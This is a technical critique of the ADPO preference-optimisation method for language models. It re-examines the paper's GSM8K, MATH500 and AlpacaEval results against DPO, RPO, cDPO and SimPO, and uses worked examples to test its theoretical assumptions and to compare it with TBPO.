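Oi and colleagues follow the set-up of Lin and colleagues, with the same $\beta$, number of passes and learning rate for DPO, so the GSM8K scores from the two papers can be compared.

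| Method | Source | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Lin and colleagues | 56.4 | 64.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lin and colleagues | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| DPO | Lin and colleagues | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term (RPO) | Lin and colleagues | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| DPO | Oi and colleagues | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| ADPO | Oi and colleagues | 68.1 | 70.0 |

The two DPO scores differ by almost 5 points for each model, which is more than ADPO's gain over DPO. Oi and colleagues' DPO baseline is the stronger of the two, so they didn't choose a weak one. But something that neither paper identifies, perhaps how the pairs were selected or a detail of the code, affects accuracy here more than the position of the sum does.

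The cDPO scores, in contrast, are identical in the two papers, at 67.9 and 72.9. Oi and colleagues may have repeated the published numbers or tested the models that Lin and colleagues released, but they don't say.

I would most like to see ADPO compared with RPO, which adds an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen response to the DPO loss. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, this term raised DPO's scores by 7.9 and 5.8 points, to within about a point of ADPO. They also found that DPO made both the correct and the wrong answers less probable during training, while RPO made the correct ones more probable. Oi and colleagues report a similar change with ADPO, which was stronger with finer segments. Because they didn't test RPO, it is unclear whether ADPO does anything for accuracy that a fine-tuning term wouldn't.

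### How finely to divide a response

Oi and colleagues trained each model with nine versions of ADPO. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

| Division | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One segment (DPO) | 74.0 | 35.9 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 74.5 | 36.1 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 75.1 | 36.1 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 75.6 | 36.9 |
| Windows of 1 token | 75.8 | 36.8 |
| 2 segments | 74.4 | 36.8 |
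| 16 segments | 74.4 | 36.2 |
| 128 segments | 75.8 | 36.9 |
| 256 segments | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| 512 segments | 75.9 | 36.9 |

On GSM8K, accuracy rises steadily as the windows get shorter. This makes sense in mathematics, because a single token can ruin an answer. Lin and colleagues took 100 wrong answers to GSM8K training problems and had the model replace only the critical token and continue from there. The model then reached the right result in about 30% of attempts, compared with none when the token stayed. A short segment separates such a token from its neighbours, although ADPO gives the token extra weight only while the segment's margin is low.

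Windows of up to four tokens did not always outperform DPO, although Oi and colleagues say they did so consistently. With windows of four tokens, Llama scored 17.4% on MATH500, below DPO's 18.0%, and three other MATH500 scores only equalled DPO's. Their claim that 128 or more segments consistently outperform DPO holds in all 24 comparisons, though in three of them the margin is a single problem. On their project page, they claim more cautiously that finer granularity can lead to better performance.

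The fixed-number family had the best averages, which the paper attributes to the absence of padding. The averages don't support this explanation well, because the two families perform about equally well when their segments are the same size, with or without padding. If a typical answer has about 135 tokens, 16 segments have about eight tokens each and 128 segments have about one. The average GSM8K score is 74.4% for 16 segments and 74.5% for windows of eight tokens, and it is 75.8% for both 128 segments and windows of one token. The fixed-number family is ahead mainly because of the run with 256 segments, where many comparisons would be one-sided.

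That lead could also be luck. On MATH500, the four models together gave 2,000 answers. ADPO with 256 segments got 37 more of them right than DPO, while ADPO with either 128 or 512 segments got 19 more. There is no obvious reason for a peak at 256. Oi and colleagues mention no separate validation set for choosing $m$, and if they picked 256 after seeing these scores, the main table overstates what ADPO would gain on new problems. A fairer estimate of the MATH500 gain is about 1 point, rather than the 1.9 the main table implies.

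### Was DPO's beta too high?

At the same $\beta$, ADPO keeps learning from a pair for much longer than DPO, but lowering $\beta$ would also keep DPO learning for longer. A fair test should therefore try DPO with a wide range of $\beta$ values, but Oi and colleagues tried only 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for DPO and then ADPO.

| Model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1.0$ | $\beta = 1.5$ |
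|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.5 → 68.6 | 64.4 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 64.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.7 → 78.9 | 77.0 → 78.3 | 75.8 → 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.9 → 88.1 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 86.7 → 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 66.9 → 70.1 | 67.8 → 70.0 | 67.6 → 69.2 |

ADPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. With each method at its best value, the gains are 4.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 2.3 points. But DPO did best at the lowest value for both Gemma and Qwen, so a lower one might have further reduced the gains for those models. For Llama and DeepSeek, DPO got worse at 0.5, which counts against this explanation.

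Slower saturation remains a plausible explanation for part of the gain, at least for Gemma and Qwen, because the range of $\beta$ tested is too narrow to rule it out. If the margins were equal at 135 positions, DPO would need a $\beta$ about 135 times smaller than ADPO's, or about 0.007, for its gradient weight to fall at the same rate. Values of 0.1 and 0.01 are common in other DPO experiments, and testing them here would have taken well under an hour per run for Llama.

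Llama's scores are also consistent with this. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 makes ADPO's own weights shrink sooner, and ADPO's lead over DPO fell from 6.1 points to 1.0.

### Larger models and more trainable parameters

ADPO raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 89.2%. The gain was smaller than for the 8B model, but both models made about a tenth fewer errors. In the earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues, the same 70B model reached 89.7% with RPO and 90.8% with cDPO.

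Oi and colleagues also varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which determines how many parameters training can adjust. At ranks of 4, 16 and 64, Llama-3-8B scored 63.5%, 64.4% and 63.8% with DPO, and 65.8%, 68.1% and 68.2% with ADPO. The extra parameters barely helped DPO, while ADPO improved up to rank 16. This is consistent with DPO no longer learning from most pairs after early training, though it doesn't show whether a lower $\beta$ would fix that.

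The test of full-parameter training, without LoRA, is harder to trust. Oi and colleagues report 67.3% on GSM8K and 20.0% on MATH500 for ADPO, compared with 64.37% and 18.00% for DPO. These DPO scores match DPO's LoRA scores to the second decimal on both benchmarks. Two such different training methods are unlikely to produce identical scores twice, so the DPO row was probably copied from the LoRA results. If so, the table compares ADPO trained on all parameters with DPO trained using LoRA. The comparison between cADPO and cDPO doesn't have this problem, and cADPO led by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH500.

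### Results in conversation

For the conversation experiments, Oi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the set-up of Meng, Xia and Chen, who developed SimPO. Each preference pair consists of the responses that PairRM ranked best and worst out of five. cDPO doesn't apply here because it needs answers that are definitely right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ADPO |
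|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | 25.3 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The scores before training and those for DPO and SimPO exactly match the table that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. Oi and colleagues probably took them from there, though they don't say so. Those baselines were carefully tuned, which makes them hard to beat. But the ADPO model was trained with different code and evaluated about two years later, and either difference could shift the scores a little.

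A separate table of segment settings shows that ADPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores of 45.8% and 41.1% come from the run with 128 segments, not the main version with 256. With 256 segments, the scores were 44.6% and 40.5%, practically the same as SimPO's 44.7% and 40.5%. Fixing $m$ at 256 after the mathematics experiments would have left ADPO with no advantage over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

Even ADPO's better run is barely distinguishable from SimPO. It leads by 1.1 points on the length-controlled win rate (standard error about 0.8), 0.6 on the plain win rate (about 1.5) and 0.6 on Arena-Hard (about 1.4). Oi and colleagues write that the improvements are consistently larger than the errors, but this is true only of the length-controlled win rate. Their description of ADPO as comparable to SimPO or better is reasonable.

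The improvement over DPO is more convincing. It is 5.5 points in the length-controlled win rate, nearly five times the standard error of the difference, and most settings of ADPO show something similar:

| Division | Length-controlled (%) | Plain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One segment (DPO) | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 45.1 | 40.8 |
| Windows of 1 token | 45.8 | 40.8 |
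| 2 segments | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| 16 segments | 44.1 | 40.2 |
| 128 segments | 45.8 | 41.1 |
| 256 segments | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| 512 segments | 44.7 | 40.3 |

In conversation, sixteen segments were enough for most of the gain, whereas in mathematics they had hardly any effect. One possible reason is that quality in conversation depends on properties such as tone and relevance, which extend over many tokens, so there is less to gain from isolating single tokens. The plain win rates hardly vary among the eight versions of ADPO, and on Arena-Hard ADPO leads DPO by 1.8 points, less than the standard error of the difference. The evidence from conversation therefore rests mainly on one metric for one model.

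### Response length

Oi and colleagues also report average response lengths on the mathematics benchmarks but do not give the unit. The table lists the lengths for DPO followed by ADPO, and for cDPO followed by cADPO.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO → ADPO | cDPO → cADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 318 → 343 | 520 → 308 |
| | MATH500 | 870 → 918 | 1,860 → 847 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GSM8K | 391 → 519 | 334 → 287 |
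| | MATH500 | 895 → 2,192 | 1,175 → 841 |
| Qwen-3-8B | GSM8K | 300 → 295 | 300 → 314 |
| | MATH500 | 514 → 526 | 527 → 510 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 258 → 281 | 262 → 250 |
| | MATH500 | 683 → 663 | 697 → 630 |

The ADPO paper describes ADPO's responses as slightly longer than DPO's and suggests that comparing prefixes encourages the model to write out its intermediate steps. The change is small for most of the models. The exception is Gemma, whose MATH500 responses became 2.4 times as long, with a gain of seven correct answers out of 500. More detailed reasoning could explain the increase, but so could a minority of responses that repeat themselves or don't stop. The average length doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and reporting the median length or the share of responses that reached the length limit would have helped to do so.

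Something similar may explain one of cADPO's largest gains. Llama's MATH500 responses were more than twice as long after cDPO as after DPO, and its score was lower. cADPO brought the length back to 847 and raised the score by 3.4 points. If cDPO had caused runaway responses, part of that gain would come from getting the model to stop. Oi and colleagues suggest instead that extra steps let a model trained with cDPO dilute the penalty on critical tokens, and that comparing segments separately prevents this.

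### Where the rewards appear, and what ADPO costs

Oi and colleagues also measured the difference between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses at each relative position for Llama-3-8B. Early in training, the differences were concentrated in the middle and later parts of the responses. They then moved towards the beginning, and by the end of training they were mostly in the final part, where the answer appears. Oi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ADPO assigns credit to the prefixes that matter most.

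The evidence is weaker than that. A correct and a wrong solution almost always differ in their final answer, so any method that learns to separate them might show a large difference there. The analysis doesn't include the same curves for DPO, which would show whether the pattern comes from ADPO. It also includes no check of the rewards against known errors, like the one Rafailov and colleagues did by altering the salary in a summary.

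ADPO takes only slightly longer to train than DPO, because it needs only the token probabilities that DPO already computes. Training Llama-3-8B on GSM8K took 2,202 seconds with DPO and between 2,226 and 2,327 seconds with ADPO, an increase of at most 5.7%. Part of this increase may be noise, since ADPO with one segment is mathematically the same as DPO but took 32 seconds longer.

In their summary for ICML, Oi and colleagues say that ADPO consistently outperforms DPO. The scores support this for 128 segments or more, but all come from the group that proposed the method. DPO's accuracy differed so much between two papers with the same stated settings that a replication by another group would be more useful than further benchmarks from this one. Training takes little compute, so a replication is feasible, and Oi and colleagues say they will release their code and models.

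## What the prefix-by-prefix comparison assumes

Even if another group replicated ADPO's scores, the derivation could still be wrong, because a loss can work for reasons that its derivation leaves out. The derivation includes claims about how annotators choose, which policy is optimal and what it means to compare two tokens, and small examples can test these claims. The calculations below don't appear in the ADPO paper, but they need little more than its definitions and some algebra.

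### A label that requires unanimity

In the four-token example, if the comparisons are independent, the chosen response wins at every position with probability 0.082. The rejected response wins at every position with probability 0.020, which is the same product with the signs of the margins reversed. The two probabilities add up to 0.103. The remaining 0.897 is the total probability of the 14 outcomes in which each response wins at some positions and loses at others.

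An annotator can't report any of those 14 mixed outcomes, because the label applies to the whole response. With more comparisons, the mixed outcomes take up almost all the probability. At the start of training, when every comparison is even, the two unanimous outcomes of $T$ comparisons have a total probability of $2^{1-T}$, which is 0.125 for four positions and about $10^{-77}$ for 256 segments.

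A proper probability for the label has to ignore the mixed outcomes. Let $A = \prod_i \sigma(d_i)$ be the probability that the chosen response wins everywhere and $B = \prod_i \sigma(-d_i)$ the probability that the rejected one does. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$, the ratio $A/B$ is $e^d$, where $d$ is the total margin. Given that all positions agree, the chosen response therefore wins with probability

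$$\frac{A}{A+B} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d).$$

This is exactly DPO's probability. In the example, 0.082 divided by 0.103 is 0.802, or $\sigma(1.4)$. Taking logarithms splits ADPO's loss for one pair into two parts:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \sigma(d_i) \;=\; \underbrace{-\log \sigma(d)}_{\text{DPO loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(-\log\Big[\prod_i \sigma(d_i) + \prod_i \sigma(-d_i)\Big]\Big)}_{\text{agreement penalty}}.$$

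In the example, $2.496 = 0.220 + 2.276$. The agreement penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that all positions agree, and is zero when there is only one segment.

### What the agreement penalty does

The agreement penalty doesn't depend on the label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every margin, which exchanges $A$ and $B$ and leaves their sum unchanged. A developer could therefore compute the penalty for an unjudged pair. ADPO learns from the annotator's choice only through the DPO term, and the penalty is a regulariser.

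For small margins, the penalty is approximately

$$(T-1)\log 2 \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i<j} d_i d_j,$$

so it falls when the margins at different positions have the same sign. In the four-token example, it has risen from 2.079 at the start of training to 2.276, because the second position disagrees with the other three.

The penalty gives ADPO a separate weight at each position $i$ by adding $\sigma(d) - \sigma(d_i)$ to DPO's weight. In the example, it adds 0.49 at the second position, where the margin is −0.8, and subtracts 0.04 at the third, where the margin of 1.7 is above the total of 1.4.

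But the penalty can also work against the preference label, because the positions can all agree on the wrong order. If each of four positions has a margin of −0.35, DPO's weight is 0.80 at every position and ADPO's is 0.59, so ADPO corrects the pair more slowly.

The penalty also changes the margin ADPO fits when annotators disagree. Suppose they judge the same pair many times and pick one response 73% of the time. DPO fits this best with a total margin of 1. ADPO applies the same 73% at every position, so if training can set the four margins freely, each becomes 1 and the total becomes 4 (or 256 with 256 segments). In a single Bradley-Terry comparison, a margin of 4 would mean that annotators preferred the response 98% of the time.

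At a given $\beta$, then, ADPO learns from a pair for longer than DPO, and its target total margin can also be larger, unless comparisons with other responses limit the margins. This is another reason to test DPO with much lower values of $\beta$ before attributing ADPO's gains to prefixes.

The best defence of ADPO is to treat its product as a "composite likelihood" rather than as the probability of a label. A composite likelihood multiplies the likelihoods of related events as if they were independent, and it can still give good estimates if each factor is correct by itself. The factors here are correct only if the label for the whole response is also a fair label for each position. That is plausible when one response is better throughout, but less so for the two cookie answers, in which almost every position is a tie.

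A weaker defence is that the penalty is simply a useful regulariser. An experiment could test this by multiplying the penalty by a constant $\lambda$, which gives position $i$ a weight of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-d) + \lambda\,\sigma(-d_i).$$

DPO has $\lambda = 0$ and ADPO has $\lambda = 1$. Oi and colleagues vary the number of segments, which changes the groups of tokens that have to agree, but always apply the full penalty. If accuracy peaked at a value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the product of comparisons would have no special status.

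### Normalising at each prefix

The optimal RLHF policy in DPO's derivation is normalised over complete responses, while ADPO's policy is normalised over next tokens. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls the first kind of model globally normalised and the second locally normalised.

Any distribution over responses can take either form, but the conversion must account for later tokens. Suppose responses have two tokens, each either a or b, the reference model gives both equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The response aa has a reward of $\ln 3$ and the other three have a reward of 0. Exponentiating the rewards gives weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so aa has a probability of 1/2 under the RLHF optimum.

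Now suppose the reward arrives at the last token, as it usually does in RLHF. Neither first token has any reward, so local normalisation gives each a probability of 1/2. After an initial a, a second a has weight 3 and b has weight 1, so the second a has probability 3/4. The policy therefore produces aa only 3/8 of the time, because the first token's probability does not reflect that an initial a keeps the rewarded response possible.

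The difference can be very large for longer responses. Suppose responses have ten tokens and only the all-*a* response has a nonzero reward, $\ln 1023$ (about 6.9). The RLHF optimum gives that response a probability of 50%. Local normalisation with the reward at the last token gives it 0.2%, because each of the first nine tokens has only a 50% chance of being *a*.

The general condition follows from comparing the two formulas. Both have $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ on top. The global version divides it by $Z(x)$, while the local version divides it by the product of the partition functions at all the prefixes. The two policies are the same only if

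$$\prod_{i=1}^{T} Z(x, y_{<i}) = Z(x) \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

In the two-token example with the reward at the end, the product is 2 for responses that start with a and 1 for those that start with b. The condition fails, and the policy assigns too little probability to responses that start with a.

The ADPO paper claims in Corollary 2 that ADPO preserves the RLHF optimum, but the corollary doesn't address this condition. Its proof normalises once over complete responses, so the result holds for any division of the reward and doesn't describe the locally normalised policy in ADPO's loss.

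### A division of the reward that works

Oi and colleagues could fairly reply that some division of the reward always satisfies the condition. In the two-token example, an initial *a* can receive a reward of $\ln 2$ and an initial *b* a reward of 0. After an initial *a*, a second *a* receives $\ln 1.5$ and a *b* receives $-\ln 2$. After an initial *b*, both tokens receive 0. The totals are still $\ln 3$ for *aa* and 0 for the other responses. Local normalisation now gives an initial *a* a probability of 2/3 and a second *a* after it a probability of 3/4, so *aa* has the correct probability of 1/2.

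For longer responses, we can give each token its soft advantage, from the token-level analysis by Rafailov and colleagues, and add the value of the starting state to the first token so that the total equals the response's reward. Subtracting the local partition function then leaves only the soft advantages. ADPO's loss contains only log-ratios, so it never has to specify how the reward is divided among tokens, and we can read it as assuming this division.

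This rescues the claim that ADPO can represent the optimal policy. It doesn't follow that ADPO's loss leads there. Suppose annotators compare all pairs among the four responses equally often, following the Bradley-Terry model for complete responses, and the policy can be any distribution. With unlimited data, minimising each loss gives the following probabilities, with the locally normalised policy for comparison:

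| Policy | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum, and minimum of the DPO loss | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Local normalisation, reward at the last token | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Minimum of the ADPO loss, one token per segment | 0.432 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

ADPO misses the optimum here because its loss penalises differences between the margins at each position, and correct credit assignment creates such differences. Take ab and ba, which have the same reward. Under the optimal policy, ab has the better first token, since it keeps aa possible, and the worse second token, since it rules aa out. The margins are 0.69 and −0.69, which cancel in DPO's sum. ADPO's loss for these margins is 1.50, compared with 1.39 if both were 0. Minimising this loss pulls the two margins towards each other and away from their correct values.

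The difference between 0.432 and 0.5 is modest, and real training departs from the theory in larger ways. Still, with ideal data DPO recovers the RLHF optimum and ADPO doesn't, so DPO's justification doesn't apply to ADPO.

### A shift that changes preferences

The derivation also relies on shifting the reward to remove the local partition function. Oi and colleagues call the old and new rewards equivalent, but the two can predict different preferences, unlike equivalent rewards in DPO.

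In the two-token example with the reward at the end, the partition function is 2 after an initial a and 1 everywhere else. The shift therefore subtracts $\ln 2$ from both aa and ab:

| Response | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| ab | 0 | −0.69 |
| ba | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 |

Before the shift, ab and ba tie, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. After it, the model predicts that they will pick ba two times out of three. The probability that aa beats ba also falls, from 0.75 to 0.60. Only comparisons between responses with the same first token, such as aa and ab, stay the same. Using ADPO's product instead of the total doesn't restore the tie, because the second comparison between ab and ba still changes from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3.

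Two rewards can be equivalent under Oi and colleagues' definition even if one favours longer responses more than the other. Suppose every token, including the one that ends the response, gets a bonus of 0.01. The bonus adds the same amount to all candidate tokens at each prefix, so the rewards with and without it count as equivalent. But it gives a 200-token response a total reward 1 higher than that of an equally good 100-token response, which changes both the predicted preference and the RLHF optimum.

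*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning more generally. An agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly, while one that gains 1 point per step does best by staying away. Adding 2 points to every step turns the first task into the second, but it doesn't change the difference in total reward between two sequences of equal length. If people compare such sequences by total reward, their preferences can't show which task the agent faces. ADPO's comparisons between single tokens have the same limitation because both options are one token long.

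Oi and colleagues can reply that the preference model is self-consistent because it contains the shifted reward from the outset. The shifted reward's local partition functions are all 1, so local and global normalisation agree, and ADPO's locally normalised policy is the exact RLHF optimum for that reward.

But using the shifted reward then assumes something about people's preferences, and how plausible that assumption is depends on how the original reward was divided among the tokens. If the reward arrives at the last token, the shifted reward treats ab as worse than ba, which contradicts the judgement of an annotator who finds them equally good. If the reward is divided by the soft-advantage recipe, the shift subtracts only the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response, so ab and ba remain tied. The division that corrects the optimal policy therefore also corrects the preferences.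 It also means that annotators would have to be comparing soft advantages at each position.

### Comparing tokens by regret

ADPO's margin at each position contains only the log-ratios of the latest tokens. It therefore doesn't measure which of two unfinished responses is better so far, although the phrase "prefix-wise comparison" suggests that it does.

Comparing whole prefixes would require cumulative margins, which are 0.4, −0.4, 1.3 and 1.4 in the four-token example. The value equation that Xiao and colleagues used for POET justifies these sums as a measure of a prefix's quality. Applying a sigmoid to each cumulative margin would give a loss of 1.89 instead of 2.50. It would also give earlier tokens more influence, because the first token affects all four comparisons and the last affects only one.

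The work of Knox and colleagues helps to explain what a comparison between latest tokens could mean. They contrast two accounts of how people choose between short sequences of actions. Under the partial return model, which most earlier work assumed, people compare the total reward within each sequence. Under their regret model, people compare how far each sequence falls short of the best available decisions:

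$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A^*(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_t A^*(s_t^l, a_t^l)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The optimal advantage $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and regret is minus the sum of these advantages.

In one example from Knox and colleagues, two cars are near a brick wall. The first is speeding towards it but hasn't crashed yet, so it hasn't lost any reward. The second escapes a crash with only a scrape and loses a little. The first car is therefore preferred under partial return, whereas most people would probably prefer the second, as the regret model does. Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery task on a grid, and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did.

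The two accounts make identical predictions for complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that they coincide when both sequences start in the same state, both end in a terminal state, and each action has only one possible result. Complete responses to the same prompt meet the first two conditions, and text generation meets the third because appending a token has only one possible result. We therefore can't use preference labels for complete responses to determine which account is right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that the predominant method for fine-tuning language models follows from either account.

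The partial-return and regret accounts differ for single tokens. When the reward arrives at the end, the first tokens of aa and ba both have a reward of 0 under partial return, so they tie and the label at that position is noise. Under regret, the initial a is the better decision because the rewarded response is still possible after it. With the KL penalty included, the soft advantages are 0.29 for a and −0.41 for b, and a wins with a probability of 2/3.

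Regret is therefore the more favourable reading for ADPO. A token's log-ratio times $\beta$ is its soft advantage under the optimal policy, so each factor in ADPO's product is a regret comparison between two sequences of one token. It asks which response made the better choice of next token, given where each of them stood. (Soft advantages can be positive, unlike those of Knox and colleagues, so the match isn't exact.)

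This reading gives each factor a meaning, but it doesn't support multiplying them. For sequences of several steps, the regret model adds the advantages and then applies the sigmoid once, which gives DPO when the sequences are two complete responses. A product would be appropriate if someone had judged each pair of tokens separately and the judgements were independent, but ADPO copies a single judgement to every position.

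Human judgements of this kind would also be hard to collect. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. Judging a token by regret means knowing how well the response could still turn out after that token and after its alternatives. A mathematician might be able to judge a step in a proof this way, but could hardly do so for every word.

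Later work by the same group leaves the question open. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reinterprets the reward model in RLHF as an optimal advantage. But in its account, the action is a whole reply in a conversation, and the next state includes what the user says next. The paper describes choosing the reply token by token as an artificial restriction, and explicitly takes no position on whether to treat that choice as a reinforcement learning problem.

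### Pairing tokens by position

Even if a regret comparison between two tokens makes sense, the choice of which tokens to compare is arbitrary once the responses have diverged. Up to the first difference, both tokens in a pair follow the same text. After that, ADPO pairs tokens by their position in the sequence, or by the position of the segments they belong to. The fifth word of one answer might be part of a calculation while the fifth word of the other introduces one.

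The token-level results for DPO don't cover pairs of single tokens from two responses. Rafailov and colleagues require the two sequences in a comparison to start from the same state and end as finished responses. After the responses diverge, the two tokens in a pair start from different states, and every token except a response's last leaves it unfinished.

A small change to the four-token example shows how much the pairing can matter. Suppose the rejected response starts with an extra filler word whose log-ratio is 0, and the other tokens keep their log-ratios. The table pads the chosen response with a fifth position, whose log-ratio is also 0.

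| Position | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | ADPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.550 |

The total margin is still 1.4, so DPO's loss and its weight of 0.198 don't change. Under ADPO, the weight on the third chosen token rises from 0.154 to 0.426, because that token is now paired with a rejected token whose log-ratio is 0.6 instead of −0.8. The chosen response is unchanged, and the filler word doesn't affect quality.

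In ADPO's defence, pairing affects only the size of an update. A token's own gradient term raises its probability if it belongs to the chosen response and lowers it if it belongs to the rejected one, whichever token it is paired with. Much of the variation in update size may average out over many pairs. Longer segments also make the method less sensitive to a misplaced word, since most tokens stay in the same segment when the text moves by one position.

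Under that defence, the weights are noisy but harmless, which fits badly with the idea that ADPO finds the positions where the policy is wrong. Shuffling the rejected response's log-ratios before pairing them would test this directly, since the total margin would stay unchanged. If accuracy also stayed the same, the benefit would come from using many sigmoids and not from comparing corresponding positions.

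Shuffling would not fix a second problem, which is that tokens following different prefixes start from states with different values. ADPO accounts for this only through the assumption built into its shifted reward. *TokenRatio* also compares tokens at the same position, but explicitly corrects for the difference between their prefixes.

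## Correcting for different prefixes, or comparing steps after the same one

When two tokens follow different prefixes, a fair comparison has to account for any difference in how promising the prefixes are. Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), proposed in *TokenRatio*, estimates this difference and corrects for it. Step-DPO and related methods avoid the problem by collecting pairs of next steps that follow the same prefix.

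### TBPO's correction

TBPO assumes a Bradley-Terry comparison at each position, in which a token's score $S$ depends on the text before it:

$$P(y_i^w \succ y_i^l \mid s_i^w, s_i^l) = \sigma\big(S(s_i^w, y_i^w) - S(s_i^l, y_i^l)\big).$$

In TBPO-Q, the score is $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,v)$, the expected reward of the finished response if the reference model writes everything after token $v$. The TDPO derivation showed that this equals $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio under the optimal policy plus $\beta \log Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ is the partition function at prefix $s$. Subtracting the rejected token's score from the chosen token's gives a corrected margin

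$$m_i = d_i + \beta \log Z(s_i^w) - \beta \log Z(s_i^l) = d_i - \beta \log w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{Z(s_i^l)}{Z(s_i^w)}.$$

The correction $w_i$ depends on the two prefixes but not on the tokens that follow them. If the chosen response already has the more promising prefix, $w_i$ is below 1 and $m_i$ is larger than $d_i$, so the latest token doesn't have to account for the whole preference. If the prefixes are identical, $w_i$ is 1.

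TBPO-A uses the advantage as the score. In the TDPO derivation, the advantage is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta$ times a forward KL divergence, so the partition functions disappear and the correction becomes

$$\log w_i = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i^l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_i^l)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i^w)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_i^w)\big].$$

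The earlier two-token example, in which AA has a reward of 2 and every other response has a reward of 0, shows the size of these corrections. The table compares the second tokens of AA (chosen) and BB (rejected) under TBPO's target policy.

| | No correction | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $d_2$ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Correction $w_2$ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Corrected margin $m_2$ | 0.57 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
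| Predicted preference for AA's token | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

*TokenRatio* describes the two versions as different approximations of the same correction. The table shows that they correct by different amounts, because they assume different preferences. TBPO-Q compares how well the two responses are likely to turn out, including any lead from earlier tokens. TBPO-A compares only how much the latest token improved each response's likely outcome.

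### Estimating the correction

Nobody can compute $Z(s)$ for a real prefix, because it depends on expected rewards over all continuations. TBPO-Q therefore adds a small network with one hidden layer to the language model's final layer to estimate $\log Z(s)$. This network's gradients do not reach the language model. The paper describes no separate target for the network, so it presumably learns from the preference loss. In that case, nothing forces its output to equal $\log Z(s)$, and a network that merely recognised chosen responses could raise $m_i$ without improving the policy.

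TBPO-A replaces the unknown optimal policy with the current one and estimates each KL divergence from a single token drawn from the reference model. The estimate is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. It is never negative and is correct on average. The token has to be a fresh draw because reusing the response's own token would make the estimate's $-\log \rho$ cancel that token's log-ratio, leaving a score of $\beta(\rho - 1)$.

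### One label at every token

TBPO's loss treats every compared token of the chosen response as a winner, as ADPO's does, although *TokenRatio* says that TBPO doesn't merely copy the response's label to every position. The paper also multiplies token probabilities to get the probability that one prefix beats another, so the earlier objection about mixed outcomes applies here too.

Copying the response's label to each token is nevertheless better justified in TBPO-Q than in ADPO. At the last token, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the complete response, which is what the annotator judged. At earlier tokens, the label is a noisy judgement of the prefix, provided the reference model wrote both responses. In the example, a response that starts with A is equally likely to become AA or AB. AA beats a response that starts with B in 88% of comparisons, and AB beats it in 50%. Annotators would therefore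 favour the response that starts with A in 69% of comparisons, close to the 73% that TBPO-Q predicts for the first token.

*TokenRatio* also proves that, with enough model capacity and data covering all cases, minimising the loss gives the optimal policy for TDPO's objective. This is not the RLHF optimum, so TBPO undervalues an initial A in the example just as TDPO does.

### The Bregman family of losses

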